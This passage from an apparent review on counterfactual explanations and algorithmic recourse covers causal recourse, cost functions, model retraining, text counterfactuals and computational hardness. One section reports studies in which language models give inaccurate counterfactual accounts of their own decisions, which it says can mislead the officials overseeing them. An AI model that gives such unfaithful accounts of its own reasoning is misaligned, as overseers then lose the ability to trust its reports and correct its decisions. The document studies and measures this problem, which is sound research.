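3. Recompute everything that depends on income. Savings become 0.25 × 36.67 − 3.5 = 5.67, and the score is 2.4, which is just enough.

She therefore needs about €6,667 more income instead of €10,000. Each extra €1,000 adds 0.05 to her score directly and 0.025 through the €250 she saves, so raising her score by the required 0.5 takes 0.5/0.075 ≈ 6.67 thousand euros.

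Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, rebuild the search around this calculation. Instead of looking for the nearest accepted record, they look for the cheapest intervention that leads to an accepted one:

minimise cost(A; x) over feasible actions A, subject to f(x_A) = "lend"

where x_A is the record that results after the effects of A have spread. The cost covers only what the person does herself. With the same spreads as before, the pay rise costs 6.67/8, or 0.83, while the original explanation asked for a rise costing 1.25. Yet the record she ends up with is 1.67 away from her present one, because her savings have changed too. A search for the nearest record would have passed it over.

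This also separates features that can change from features a person can act on. A person can't directly set her credit rating, but it may improve when she pays off a debt. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish between actions that override a causal link and actions that add to it. Suppose the applicant gets a €4,000 rise and a €2,000 gift. If she still saves a quarter of her rise, her savings reach €7,000 and the bank accepts her. A model that treated the gift as fixing her savings at €6,000 would wrongly predict a refusal.

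On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues' causal method advised a 32-year-old man to apply a year later for a loan $800 smaller. The nearest counterfactual would have had him wait six years. Across 50 people, acting on nearest counterfactuals cost on average 39% more than the causal method's actions for one type of model and 65% more for another. The direction of this result was guaranteed, since they prove that their lowest-cost action can't cost more if the causal model is right. The percentages depend on their cost function and on causal equations fitted by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice in practice.

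Knowing the causal links can also show that advice won't work, as with the borrower in the first section who would spend all her extra income. Timing matters too, because the equation for savings doesn't specify when the extra money arrives. An applicant who reapplies a month after her rise will have the higher income but hardly any of the extra savings.

### Interventions, miracles and backtracking

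An intervention works much like the small miracle that makes Nixon press the button in Lewis's favoured world. Setting the applicant's income to €36,667 overrides one equation, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the consequences follow. Kasirzadeh and Smart observe that both theories involve deciding which facts to hold fixed, varying the antecedent and tracing the effect.

Lewis needed a ranking of worlds to determine which facts stay fixed, which exposed him to Hájek's finger-clicking objection. In a causal model, the arrows between variables determine this instead, so the problem doesn't arise, but the arrows have to be correct. Choosing among the actions that would work still requires a ranking, which the cost function supplies. The exchange rate between pounds and years is now part of that function.

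In these terms, the template of Wachter and colleagues amounts to intervening on every feature at once, while keeping most of them at their existing values. This is harmless when someone edits a record, but a person may be unable to do it in her own life.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps every causal law and changes the earlier conditions instead. Suppose the applicant's savings had been €9,000. An intervention puts the extra €5,000 in her account and leaves her income at €30,000, so her score is exactly 2.4. To backtrack, we work out what background factors would have produced those savings under the same two equations. She might have earned €20,000 more, or kept her income and saved €5,000 more for other reasons, or some of each.

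Choosing among these histories again requires a distance, this time between sets of background factors. With a scaled L2 distance that weights a change of €8,000 in u₁ the same as a change of €2,000 in u₂, the nearest history has €10,000 more income, and the remaining €2,500 of savings comes from other causes. Her score would then have been 2.9. With a distance that heavily penalized changes in u₁, her income would barely change, and the answer would be nearly the same as under the intervention.

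A world reached by backtracking resembles Lewis's world w2, which has no miracles but a different history. Lewis ranked w2 below the world with one small miracle. That ranking seems right for advice, because the applicant can't go back and change the conditions that produced her savings. Backtracking is better suited to diagnosis, such as when an official asks how someone with this record would normally have come to have €9,000. It also avoids combinations of features that the laws could never produce, because every law still holds.

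### From features to actions

Even a correct causal model of the features may not match what people can do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that advice based on features assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, that one scale of costs suits everyone, and that the model being explained will stay the same.

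"Increase your income" could mean asking for a rise, working longer hours or finding a new job. Suppose the bank deducts 0.2 from the score of anyone who has been in a job for less than a year. If the applicant gets her €6,667 by changing employers, she scores 2.2 and the bank refuses her again. If she waits for a rise from her current employer, she also gains time in the job, which raises the score in some models, so she might need less than the €6,667 given in the explanation.

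She may not know that time in the job counts, since the explanation mentioned only income. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation can lead people into this mistake if it omits what must stay the same. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest either listing the undisclosed features that mustn't change or adding a safety margin to the target.

An action can also affect parts of a person's life that the bank knows nothing about. Telling someone to stay in a job to build up years of employment is poor advice if they need the health insurance that a new job would provide.

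### Whose costs?

A pay rise may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), each person marks the features they can't change before the search begins, and ranks or scores the rest by difficulty. The scores become weights in the cost function. In the running example, the pay rise has a cost of 0.83 and saving another €5,000 has a cost of 2.5. If the applicant rates income as more than three times as hard to change as savings, the advice switches to savings.

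Budde and colleagues found that ruling out features person by person made recommendations less plausible and less likely to work, and left some people with none. Weighting features did less damage, but the method could still recommend the features a person least wanted to change. Taking individual limits into account also revealed differences in cost between social groups that a common cost function had hidden. Those differences are a reason to ask people about their limits, even though doing so makes the method's results look worse.

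They assume people will answer truthfully, because a false answer only gets them unsuitable advice. That holds if the bank uses the answers for nothing else. But someone who reports she can't raise her income has told the bank something useful about her prospects. Barocas and colleagues call the general problem an autonomy paradox, because a lender can tailor its advice only by intruding further into the applicant's life.

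*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) takes another approach to costs, describing a system that estimates how difficult each feature is to change. Its recommendations had an average true cost of 0.059, compared with 0.30 for the method of Ustun and colleagues. The new system missed the target score by about 0.002, while the older method hit it almost exactly. The two were compared under the conditions in which the new system had trained. The comparison was also a simulation in which each feature had one known difficulty, so it doesn't show that the system could learn how difficult a change is for a particular person.

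The standard measure of cost has hardly changed. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, measures the overall cost of the recommended changes by the mean Euclidean distance between the original and changed records. This measure penalizes a causal method for including the increase in savings that follows from a pay rise. Studies that ask people which changes they would prefer, covered in a later section, offer a better check on cost.

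### Getting accepted and actually improving

Suppose the applicant borrows €5,000 from her brother, leaves it in her account while the bank considers her application, and then returns it. She gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's prediction, from improvement, a change in the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. Taking cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get her in, but only something like vaccination lowers her risk of infection.

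The causal search of Karimi and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it also targets only the model's decision. Limits on which features may change don't prevent it either. Ustun and colleagues print a flipset for a young adult that includes a change from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one such payment.

König and colleagues therefore search instead for the action that takes the least effort while giving the person at least a chosen probability γ of actually having the good outcome. This restricts the advice to causes of the outcome. If the decision threshold is t and the predictions remain accurate after people act, the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For example, if γ is 95% and t is 50%, the person has at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

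In a simulation of hiring programmers, the advice from both ordinary counterfactuals and acceptance-focused causal recourse was for every candidate to polish their GitHub profile, the public record of their coding work. Almost none became better qualified. The advice from the improvement-focused method was to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort. Candidates who followed it were usually still accepted when a different model of similar accuracy made the decision, whereas those who followed advice aimed only at acceptance were often rejected. These tests assumed that the causal model was correct.

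This complicates Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that a bank should promise to lend if the applicant meets the stated terms. König and colleagues object that if meeting the terms doesn't improve her ability to repay, the promise commits the bank to misclassifying her. But without a promise, she may spend a year meeting terms that no longer apply. Advice that does improve her ability to repay eases this conflict, because any accurate model should reflect the improvement.

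### When advice changes the model

Advice can itself cause the model to change. If many candidates install a tool that adds fake activity to their GitHub profiles, that activity stops indicating skill, and the employer's next model will give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by refitting models on a mixture of original applicants and people who had followed the advice. In a college admissions setting based on real data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for those who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or acceptance-focused recourse, but stayed the same for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The simulation deliberately made the non-causal features easier to change, so the drop illustrates how badly such advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often it fails in practice.

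Acting on causes isn't always safe either. In one constructed case, an employer rejects only candidates who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and these candidates tend to lack autonomy, an unrecorded trait that the job requires. When they all get degrees, the average degree holder becomes less qualified. Once these candidates make up a fifth of the data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

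Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, look for a model that would stay the same if the lender retrained it on people who had followed its advice. They prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model if, among other conditions, people don't respond too strongly. In their experiments, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. They use a simple setting with a linear score and quadratic costs, where the best action is the same for every applicant.

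The cut-off can also change while the scoring formula stays the same. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) considers decisions with a limited number of places. If a lender funds only its 100 highest scorers and 50 refused applicants raise their scores to just above last year's cut-off, the cut-off rises and some of those 50 are refused again.

### When a causal model is unnecessary

Wachter and colleagues also defend leaving causation out because accurate causal models are hard to build. Their critics largely agree that this is difficult. Karimi and colleagues, for example, accept that the true causal model is rarely known, and they recommend counterfactual explanations for auditing data. But they add that treating features as independent is itself a causal assumption, so ignoring causation doesn't avoid making one.

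This defence holds completely for understanding a past decision and mostly for contesting one, but it fails for advice about the future. It holds only mostly for contesting a decision because one error can affect several entries. Correcting a mistyped income also changes any entry the bank calculated from it, such as the ratio of debt to income, and if the bank has merged the applicant's file with a stranger's, many entries will be wrong together.

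König and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation for contesting a decision should be faithful to the model, even when it names something the person can't change, such as country of origin, while advice should be faithful to the real-world process. A bank could therefore send a refused applicant two differently labelled statements. In the first, it would tell her that €10,000 more income with nothing else changed would have reversed the decision. In the second, it would tell her that a rise of about €6,667 should be enough if she saves a quarter of it.

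A provider without a causal model can still state the limits of its advice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance by $10,000. She plans to save the money over two years and assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that saving more than $10,000 can't hurt. With a complex model, either assumption could be wrong. They propose adding a card to the explanation. In an example based on German loan data, an applicant reads on the card that she should open a savings account and put in 100 marks, but that this will work only if she doesn't also open a checking account.

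## Explaining decisions about text, including explanations by language models themselves

A distance function can compare two versions of a loan record column by column because both have the same columns. This doesn't work for sentences, where a change can add, delete or reorder words, and no unit like pounds or years measures how far "broke" is from "short of money". Words also can't change by small amounts, so the gradient search that Wachter and colleagues ran on tables needs adapting. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), summarised in *CREST* (2023), offers one adaptation. MiCE blanks out the words that most affect the classifier's output, has a language model fill the gaps, and searches for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

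### One sentence, four nearest changes

Suppose a bank asks loan applicants to describe their circumstances, and one writes "I am now out of work". A text classifier rejects this sentence but would have accepted any of the four below. The edit counts are exact, but the values in the last two columns are invented, because real ones depend on the model that computes them.

| Changed sentence | Words edited | Characters edited | Embedding distance | Loss ratio |
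|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am now of work | 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| I am not out of work | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| I am now between jobs | 3 | 9 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| I am now back at work | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Martens and Provost's word-removal method could produce only the first of these, "I am now of work". Removing "out" shows that the word mattered, but nobody would write the resulting sentence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) replaces such words with a blank marker to preserve the grammar.

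Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. MiCE counts edited words and divides by the length of the original, so "of work" and "not out of work" tie at 1/6. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) counts characters, which makes "I am not out of work" the nearest because it changes only one letter, even though that change reverses the meaning.

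An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For embeddings e and e′, a common distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

*TIGTEC* (2023) measures distance with embeddings because edit distance ignores meaning. Under this metric, the nearest sentence that changes the decision is "I am now between jobs". Because it describes the same situation as the original, it doesn't tell the applicant what would have had to be different in her life. It does show an auditor that the classifier reacts to wording, much as an image classifier reacts to an adversarial example.

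Fluency measures how natural a sentence is. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021) calculates it by dividing a language model's loss on the changed sentence by its loss on the original, where a high loss means the model predicts the words badly. "I am now back at work" ranks first by this measure. But fluency doesn't measure distance from the original, since a natural sentence about the weather would also score well. Its role for text is roughly that of plausibility for tables, and researchers report it alongside a distance.

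*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* aims for changes that stay close to the original text in both wording and meaning. This aim is questionable when a decision should depend on meaning, because any change that rightly reverses the decision must alter the meaning. A search that minimises embedding distance will favour changes that should not affect the decision. Such changes help to find faults in the classifier but are no use as advice.

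### Asking the model to explain itself

When a language model makes the decision, an overseer can ask it what would have changed its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Unlike the searches in earlier sections, this method does not test the changed case, so the reply can be false.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, give an example from school arithmetic. A Llama model correctly worked out the weight of a box of sweets as 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed one quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when they gave it that problem afresh.

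Measuring whether such a change is larger than necessary requires knowing the nearest one that works, and nobody can check every possible text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* gets round this with three small tables, whose rows a template turns into ordinary sentences:

- Income: does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 records)
- House prices: does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 records)
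- Heart disease: does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 records)

Each table contains every combination of the permitted values, so asking a model about every record maps its whole decision boundary and shows the nearest record with the other answer. This works even if the model's answers are wrong.

The experiment used seven models and two prompts. The first prompt asked for a revised record that would have received the other answer. The second asked for the smallest such revision, just across the model's "internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate Gower distance. Validity was the share of revised records that received the other answer in a new conversation. Excess distance was the Gower distance from the original record to the revised one, minus the distance to the nearest record that would have received the other answer,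 averaged over valid explanations only.

For example, a house might have 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and increasing its area to 4,000 square feet might be enough to change the model's answer. The changed record would be at a distance of 0.026 from the original. If the model proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance would be 0.642, an excess of 0.616 over the smaller change. OpenAI's o3 proposed this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price.

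The table gives validity followed by excess distance.

| Model | Income, any change | Income, smallest | House, any change | House, smallest | Heart, any change | Heart, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.32 | 15%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.19 | 32%, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 15%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.41 | 10%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 11%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.35 | 13%, 0.01 | 94%, 0.41 | 34%, 0.02 |
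| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 10%, 0.01 | 78%, 0.30 | 21%, 0.03 | 91%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.37 | 18%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.34 | 19%, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

Averaged over models and tasks, validity fell from 97% to 28% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. The models found a nearest record 3% of the time without that request and 15% with it, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

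### Too far or not far enough

The small excess distances under the second prompt don't necessarily show precision, because guessing can produce them too. A bank clerk might know only that the income cut-off lies between £35,000 and £55,000, with every value equally likely. If he tells a refused applicant that £55,000 would have been enough, he is always right and overshoots by £10,000 on average. If he says £36,000, he is right only 5% of the time, but then overshoots by £500 on average. He can trade validity against closeness by naming a different figure, but he would need to know more about the cut-off to improve both.

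The experiment ruled out some other causes. Llama's income boundary barely changed across 50 rewordings of the question, and 91% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under all 50. The arithmetic was not always the obstacle either, since o3 picked the nearest of four records by Gower distance in all 1,000 trials. The weaker models picked correctly 58% to 72% of the time.

In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B did not seem to try to predict its own answer, and it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system. Telling the model to test candidates by imagining its own response raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* suggests that ordinary training is the reason, since it never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

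The trade-off also persisted under three other distances, including one based on embeddings. The paper labels this as the house-price test, but the test's Gower figures match those for income. The paper's printed L2 formula also leaves the standard deviation unsquared, the same error Wachter and colleagues made.

Overstating the change needed to reverse a decision has different consequences for an overseer than understating it. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant on £30,000 and would have accepted her on £40,000. If its explanation to an official gives £200,000 as enough, the explanation is true, but the boundary could be almost anywhere between £30,000 and £200,000. If it gives £32,000, the explanation is false. The false explanation is probably more dangerous, because the official will think the applicant was narrowly refused, and she may reapply after a £2,000 rise and be refused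 again.

### Newer tests and attempts at training

Results on real text look better at first. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With a basic prompt, the smallest Qwen model's edits reversed its own verdict on 17% of the reviews, and the largest Qwen model's did so on 94%. The rate was already 92% at 32 billion parameters, so most of the gain came among the smaller models. This may be why the earlier study, whose smallest model had 27 billion parameters, found no clear benefit from greater ability.

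The largest Qwen model's edits amounted to about 22% of the review's length. Kalyvas and colleagues count this as close to the original, but they didn't look for the smallest edit that would have worked. Telling models to identify the important words first usually made the edits smaller and often made them less likely to reverse the verdict.

Medical questions proved much harder. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models for the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different, specified answer correct. Only 25% of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, doubling a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin. Among the failures, 57% left the answer unchanged and 26% altered too much of the case. One DeepSeek model answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only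 10%. The specified answer was the first option that differed from the model's own, so some cases may have had no small change that worked. Other language models judged whether the changes were realistic, without clinicians.

Training can help. Doi and colleagues built examples by blanking each word of a text, finding the one that most affected the model's answer, and replacing it with a word that favoured another answer. After training on these examples, 60% of a 13-billion-parameter model's one-word edits to tweets changed its verdict, up from 30%. A one-word edit that changes the verdict is automatically the nearest by word-level edit distance, so the model improved both at changing the verdict and at staying close to the original text. But this share leaves out replies that changed more than one word, and on a sentence-comparison task it fell from 24% to 19%.

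Two other methods train a model to report what influenced its answer, without asking for the nearest change. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state how their answer would change without a cue, such as a user's hint.

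Such training can change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. Guo and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its original answers. In cases where its behaviour still changed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. The results in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) are less encouraging. Training improved self-prediction only on the kinds of question used in training, and a single round could leave the model describing its earlier behaviour.

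More recent commercial models give useful explanations in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a case and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a second, real case that differed from the first in at most two features, both with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but about 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found a benefit, though its size depended on how the changed cases were constructed.

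Helping someone predict a nearby answer is easier than locating the boundary. The excess-distance experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and none of these later studies repeated that measurement on newer models. For now, an overseer has good reason to treat a model's counterfactual as a guess until someone tests it.

### Resubmitting the changed case

The test needs access to the model and the exact instructions behind the original decision:

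1. Open a new conversation and submit the changed case with those instructions, leaving out the original decision and the explanation.
2. Check whether the model gives the promised answer. If it doesn't, the explanation is false.
3. Repeat the test if the model's answers vary from run to run.
4. If the explanation passes, submit a smaller change to see whether that would also have worked.

Checking a model's counterfactuals in the conversation that produced them can overstate or understate how many are valid. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that none of a Mistral model's counterfactuals for arithmetic problems were valid when checked in a new conversation, but 86% passed when the model could still see the earlier exchange. For film reviews, the valid share for a DeepSeek model fell from 92% in a new conversation to 54% in the original one.

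Asking the model to disregard information is no substitute for removing it from the text. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4.1's decisions about people with its decisions when the descriptions omitted race and gender. The average gap, in log-odds of a "yes", was 3.9. When they told the model to estimate what it would have decided without knowing those facts, the gap grew to 9.2. They also gave models a tool for querying a fresh copy of themselves. A provider could use such a tool to make the model test its counterfactuals before showing them to anyone.

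Resubmission can also make a bad explanation useful. If the model refuses the applicant at an income of £32,000 and accepts her at £200,000, the overseer can try £116,000, then keep trying the midpoint of whichever half contains the switch from refusal to acceptance. Eight queries narrow the gap from £168,000 to about £660. This works if only income varies and more income never hurts her application, but it can miss a nearer change in another feature.

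With text, the overseer can undo one edit at a time and resubmit. If the model still gives the new answer, that edit wasn't needed and can stay undone. Repeating this until every remaining edit is necessary gives a smaller explanation, though undoing the edits in a different order may leave a different set.

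## Checking an explanation against other methods and nearby cases

Resubmitting a changed case, as the previous section recommends for language models, shows whether an explanation is valid. A search over loan records already includes this check, so the explanations it returns are nearly always valid, but they can still mislead. Another method might have changed different features, or the search might have missed a nearer record. An equally accurate model might reject the changed record, or the bank's own model might reject it after a slight further change to it. An overseer with access to the model can check for each of these problems.

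### Do other methods change the same features?

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, made an early large measurement of how much methods differ. They trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each of 40 tabular datasets. They then ran twelve explanation methods on 200 cases per dataset for each model, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods, including DiCE and four versions of NICE, produce counterfactuals. The other two are Anchors, which searches for a rule that keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take, and SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to the model's output. They counted the seven most important features as SHAP's explanation.

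Write F for all the features and E_a for those that method a changes. The three main measures are:

- relative feature exclusion, the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out: |(F∖E_a) ∪ (F∖E_b) ∪ …| / |F|
- relative feature span, the share that at least one explanation includes: |E_a ∪ E_b ∪ …| / |F|
- feature disagreement of a with b, the share of a's features that b leaves out: |E_a∖E_b| / |E_a|

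Suppose a loan form has four features, and method a changes income and savings while method b changes only income. Exclusion is 75%, because income is the only one of the four features that both methods change. Span is 50%. The disagreement of a with b is 50%, but the disagreement of b with a is zero.

Across the ten counterfactual methods, exclusion averaged 99.6% for both model types. Someone free to choose the method could therefore keep almost any feature out of an explanation without making it false. A later section covers this opportunity for selective disclosure. Including a chosen feature was harder, with span averaging 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks. Adding Anchors and SHAP raised these averages to about 74% and 73%.

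The exclusion figure is less surprising than it looks, because the sparsest version of NICE changed only about 15% of the features and so excluded about 85% on its own. Excluding a feature that the model ignores is also to be expected. The last few percentage points matter more, because they mean that even a feature that looks decisive in one explanation is usually missing from another.

Span has the opposite weakness because it counts changes that the decision didn't require. GeCo, which evolves candidate records with a genetic algorithm, changed 74% of the features on average. The six methods that aim for plausible records had a joint span of 58% to 59%, compared with 36% to 37% for the four that aim only for closeness.

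The type of model hardly mattered, as the spans for the two models had a correlation above 0.99. The dataset mattered a lot, but Brughmans and colleagues found no characteristic that explained the variation, which they describe as apparently random. In their figures, though, the spans differ by feature type. For the random forests, nine of the ten datasets with only numerical features had a span above 90%, while none of the fourteen with only categorical features reached 60%. A likely reason is that the measure counts any change, however small. Two customers rarely have the same income to the euro, so a method that copies a real customer's record will change nearly every numerical column. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from differences of only a few euros.

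Methods with the same stated aim can also disagree. DiCE and the proximity version of NICE both look for a small total change, yet for the random forests, more than half of the features each one changed were missing from the other's explanation. The two methods differ in how they measure distance and how they search. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* also reports large differences between very similar methods.

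### One refusal, eight explanations

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) illustrates the problem with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. The table lists nine of the ten algorithms the paper mentions. The values appear to be codes, since an age of 278 can't be in years.

| Method | Features changed | Changes that would have led to acceptance |
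|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account 0 → 1 |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments 0 → 24 |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account 0 → 1, residence time 22 → 0.25 |
| NICE, sparsity | 4 | Residence time 22 → 0, job status 6 → 10, employment time 7 → 1, savings 125 → 136 |
| NICE, proximity | 5 | The same four, and age 16 → 34 |
| NICE, plausibility | 7 | Age 16 → 34, residence time 22 → 0, home status 1 → 3, occupation 2 → 3, employment time 7 → 1, housing expense 1 → 2, savings 125 → 136 |
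| NICE, unedited neighbour | 8 | The same seven, and job status 6 → 10 |
| What-If Tool | 14 | Every feature, including sex 2 → 1 and age 16 → 278 |
| GeCo | – | None found |

The What-If Tool and the unedited version of NICE differ more than usual in this example. Both return a real case, and across the 40 datasets less than 5% of the features that either one changed were missing from the other's explanation. Here, NICE leaves out six of the fourteen features that the What-If Tool changes.

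Comparing the rows also reveals unnecessary changes. SEDC, which was developed from Martens and Provost's word-removal method, reversed the decision by changing only the bank account, so CBR didn't need to change residence time. The sparsity version of NICE succeeded without changing age, so the proximity version didn't need to change it either.

Changing the bank account entry alone was enough to reverse the refusal, and so was changing other investments alone. Any set of entries that guaranteed the refusal must therefore have included both. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) builds on the general rule that every minimal set of features that guarantees a decision shares at least one feature with every minimal set whose change can reverse it. When an overseer receives two different valid explanations, both are correct, and it is useful to remove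 the unnecessary changes from each and read what remains as two facts about the same decision.

### Did the search find the nearest case?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest case with a different decision, while a weak one is any case with a different decision. In the running example, the nearest accepted record under scaled L1 has €10,000 more income, at a distance of 1.25. If an overseer knows that this record is the nearest, she can infer that €2,400 more savings alone would have failed, because that change has a distance of only 1.2. If she knows only that the bank would have accepted the record, she can't infer anything about smaller changes.

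Checking that an explanation works is much easier than checking that it is the nearest. Amgoud and Cooper analyse classifiers that have yes/no features and fully known logic. For these classifiers, the time needed to check that a proposed change reverses the decision grows only in proportion to the number of features. Checking that no nearer change would reverse it is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an arbitrary logical formula has no solution.

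*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on the search for these explanations. The standard question is whether the model gives the other decision to any record within a stated distance. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

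| Model | Difficulty of the search |
|---|---|
| Single linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier, where raising a feature never moves the decision backwards | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a common type | NP-complete |
| Several linear classifiers or networks combined | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, yes/no features | NP-complete |
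| Nearest-neighbour classifier, continuous features, L1 | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, continuous features, L2 | Polynomial time |

The last two rows show that the choice of distance can affect both which case is nearest and whether it can be found efficiently. Requiring plausibility can also make the search harder. With yes/no features, the search becomes NP-complete even for a single linear classifier if a neural network determines which records are plausible.

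Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p and a model of size n. The proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs. It encodes the logic problem 3-SAT in the model, so a method with this guarantee would also solve 3-SAT. The theorem concerns the penalised score that Wachter and colleagues minimise, so a poor result may be a record that misses the target rather than a valid record that lies far away.

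These results describe the worst case, and a bank's model may be much easier to search. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that the search is NP-complete for yes/no features, yet reports computing explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. Most of the theory also leaves out continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues consider it an open question how close the popular gradient methods come to the best answer for those features.

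Most software uses heuristics, which find a good record without proving that it is the best. A heuristic that returns a valid record can overstate the distance to the nearest one but never understate it. Ties are another problem. Ignatiev and colleagues formalise the closest-world idea of Stalnaker and Lewis as a list of all the nearest cases, which can be exponentially long or even infinite.

An easy check is to run several methods, score every valid record they find under one distance, and keep the smallest score. This gives an upper limit on the true minimum distance. An exact solver can supply a lower limit, even if the provider stops it early, because it records what it has ruled out. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) uses solver bounds in a similar way to measure how far the advice from a set of decision trees could be from the best available. If the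 smallest distance found is 1.5 and the solver has ruled out everything below 1.2, the official knows that an explanation based on the record at 1.5 overstates the minimum distance by at most 0.3.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept a case with reasonable properties instead of seeking the closest one, except where an application needs the exact answer. Such a case may be good enough for advice. But an official who uses the distance to judge how narrow the refusal was needs either a model whose nearest cases the provider can compute or a pair of limits on the distance, like the pair above.

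### Would an equally accurate model accept the change?

A bank that trains its model twice, with different random starting points or slightly different data, may get two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual applicants. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one such model often fail on the others, a particular problem for a bank that updates its model regularly.

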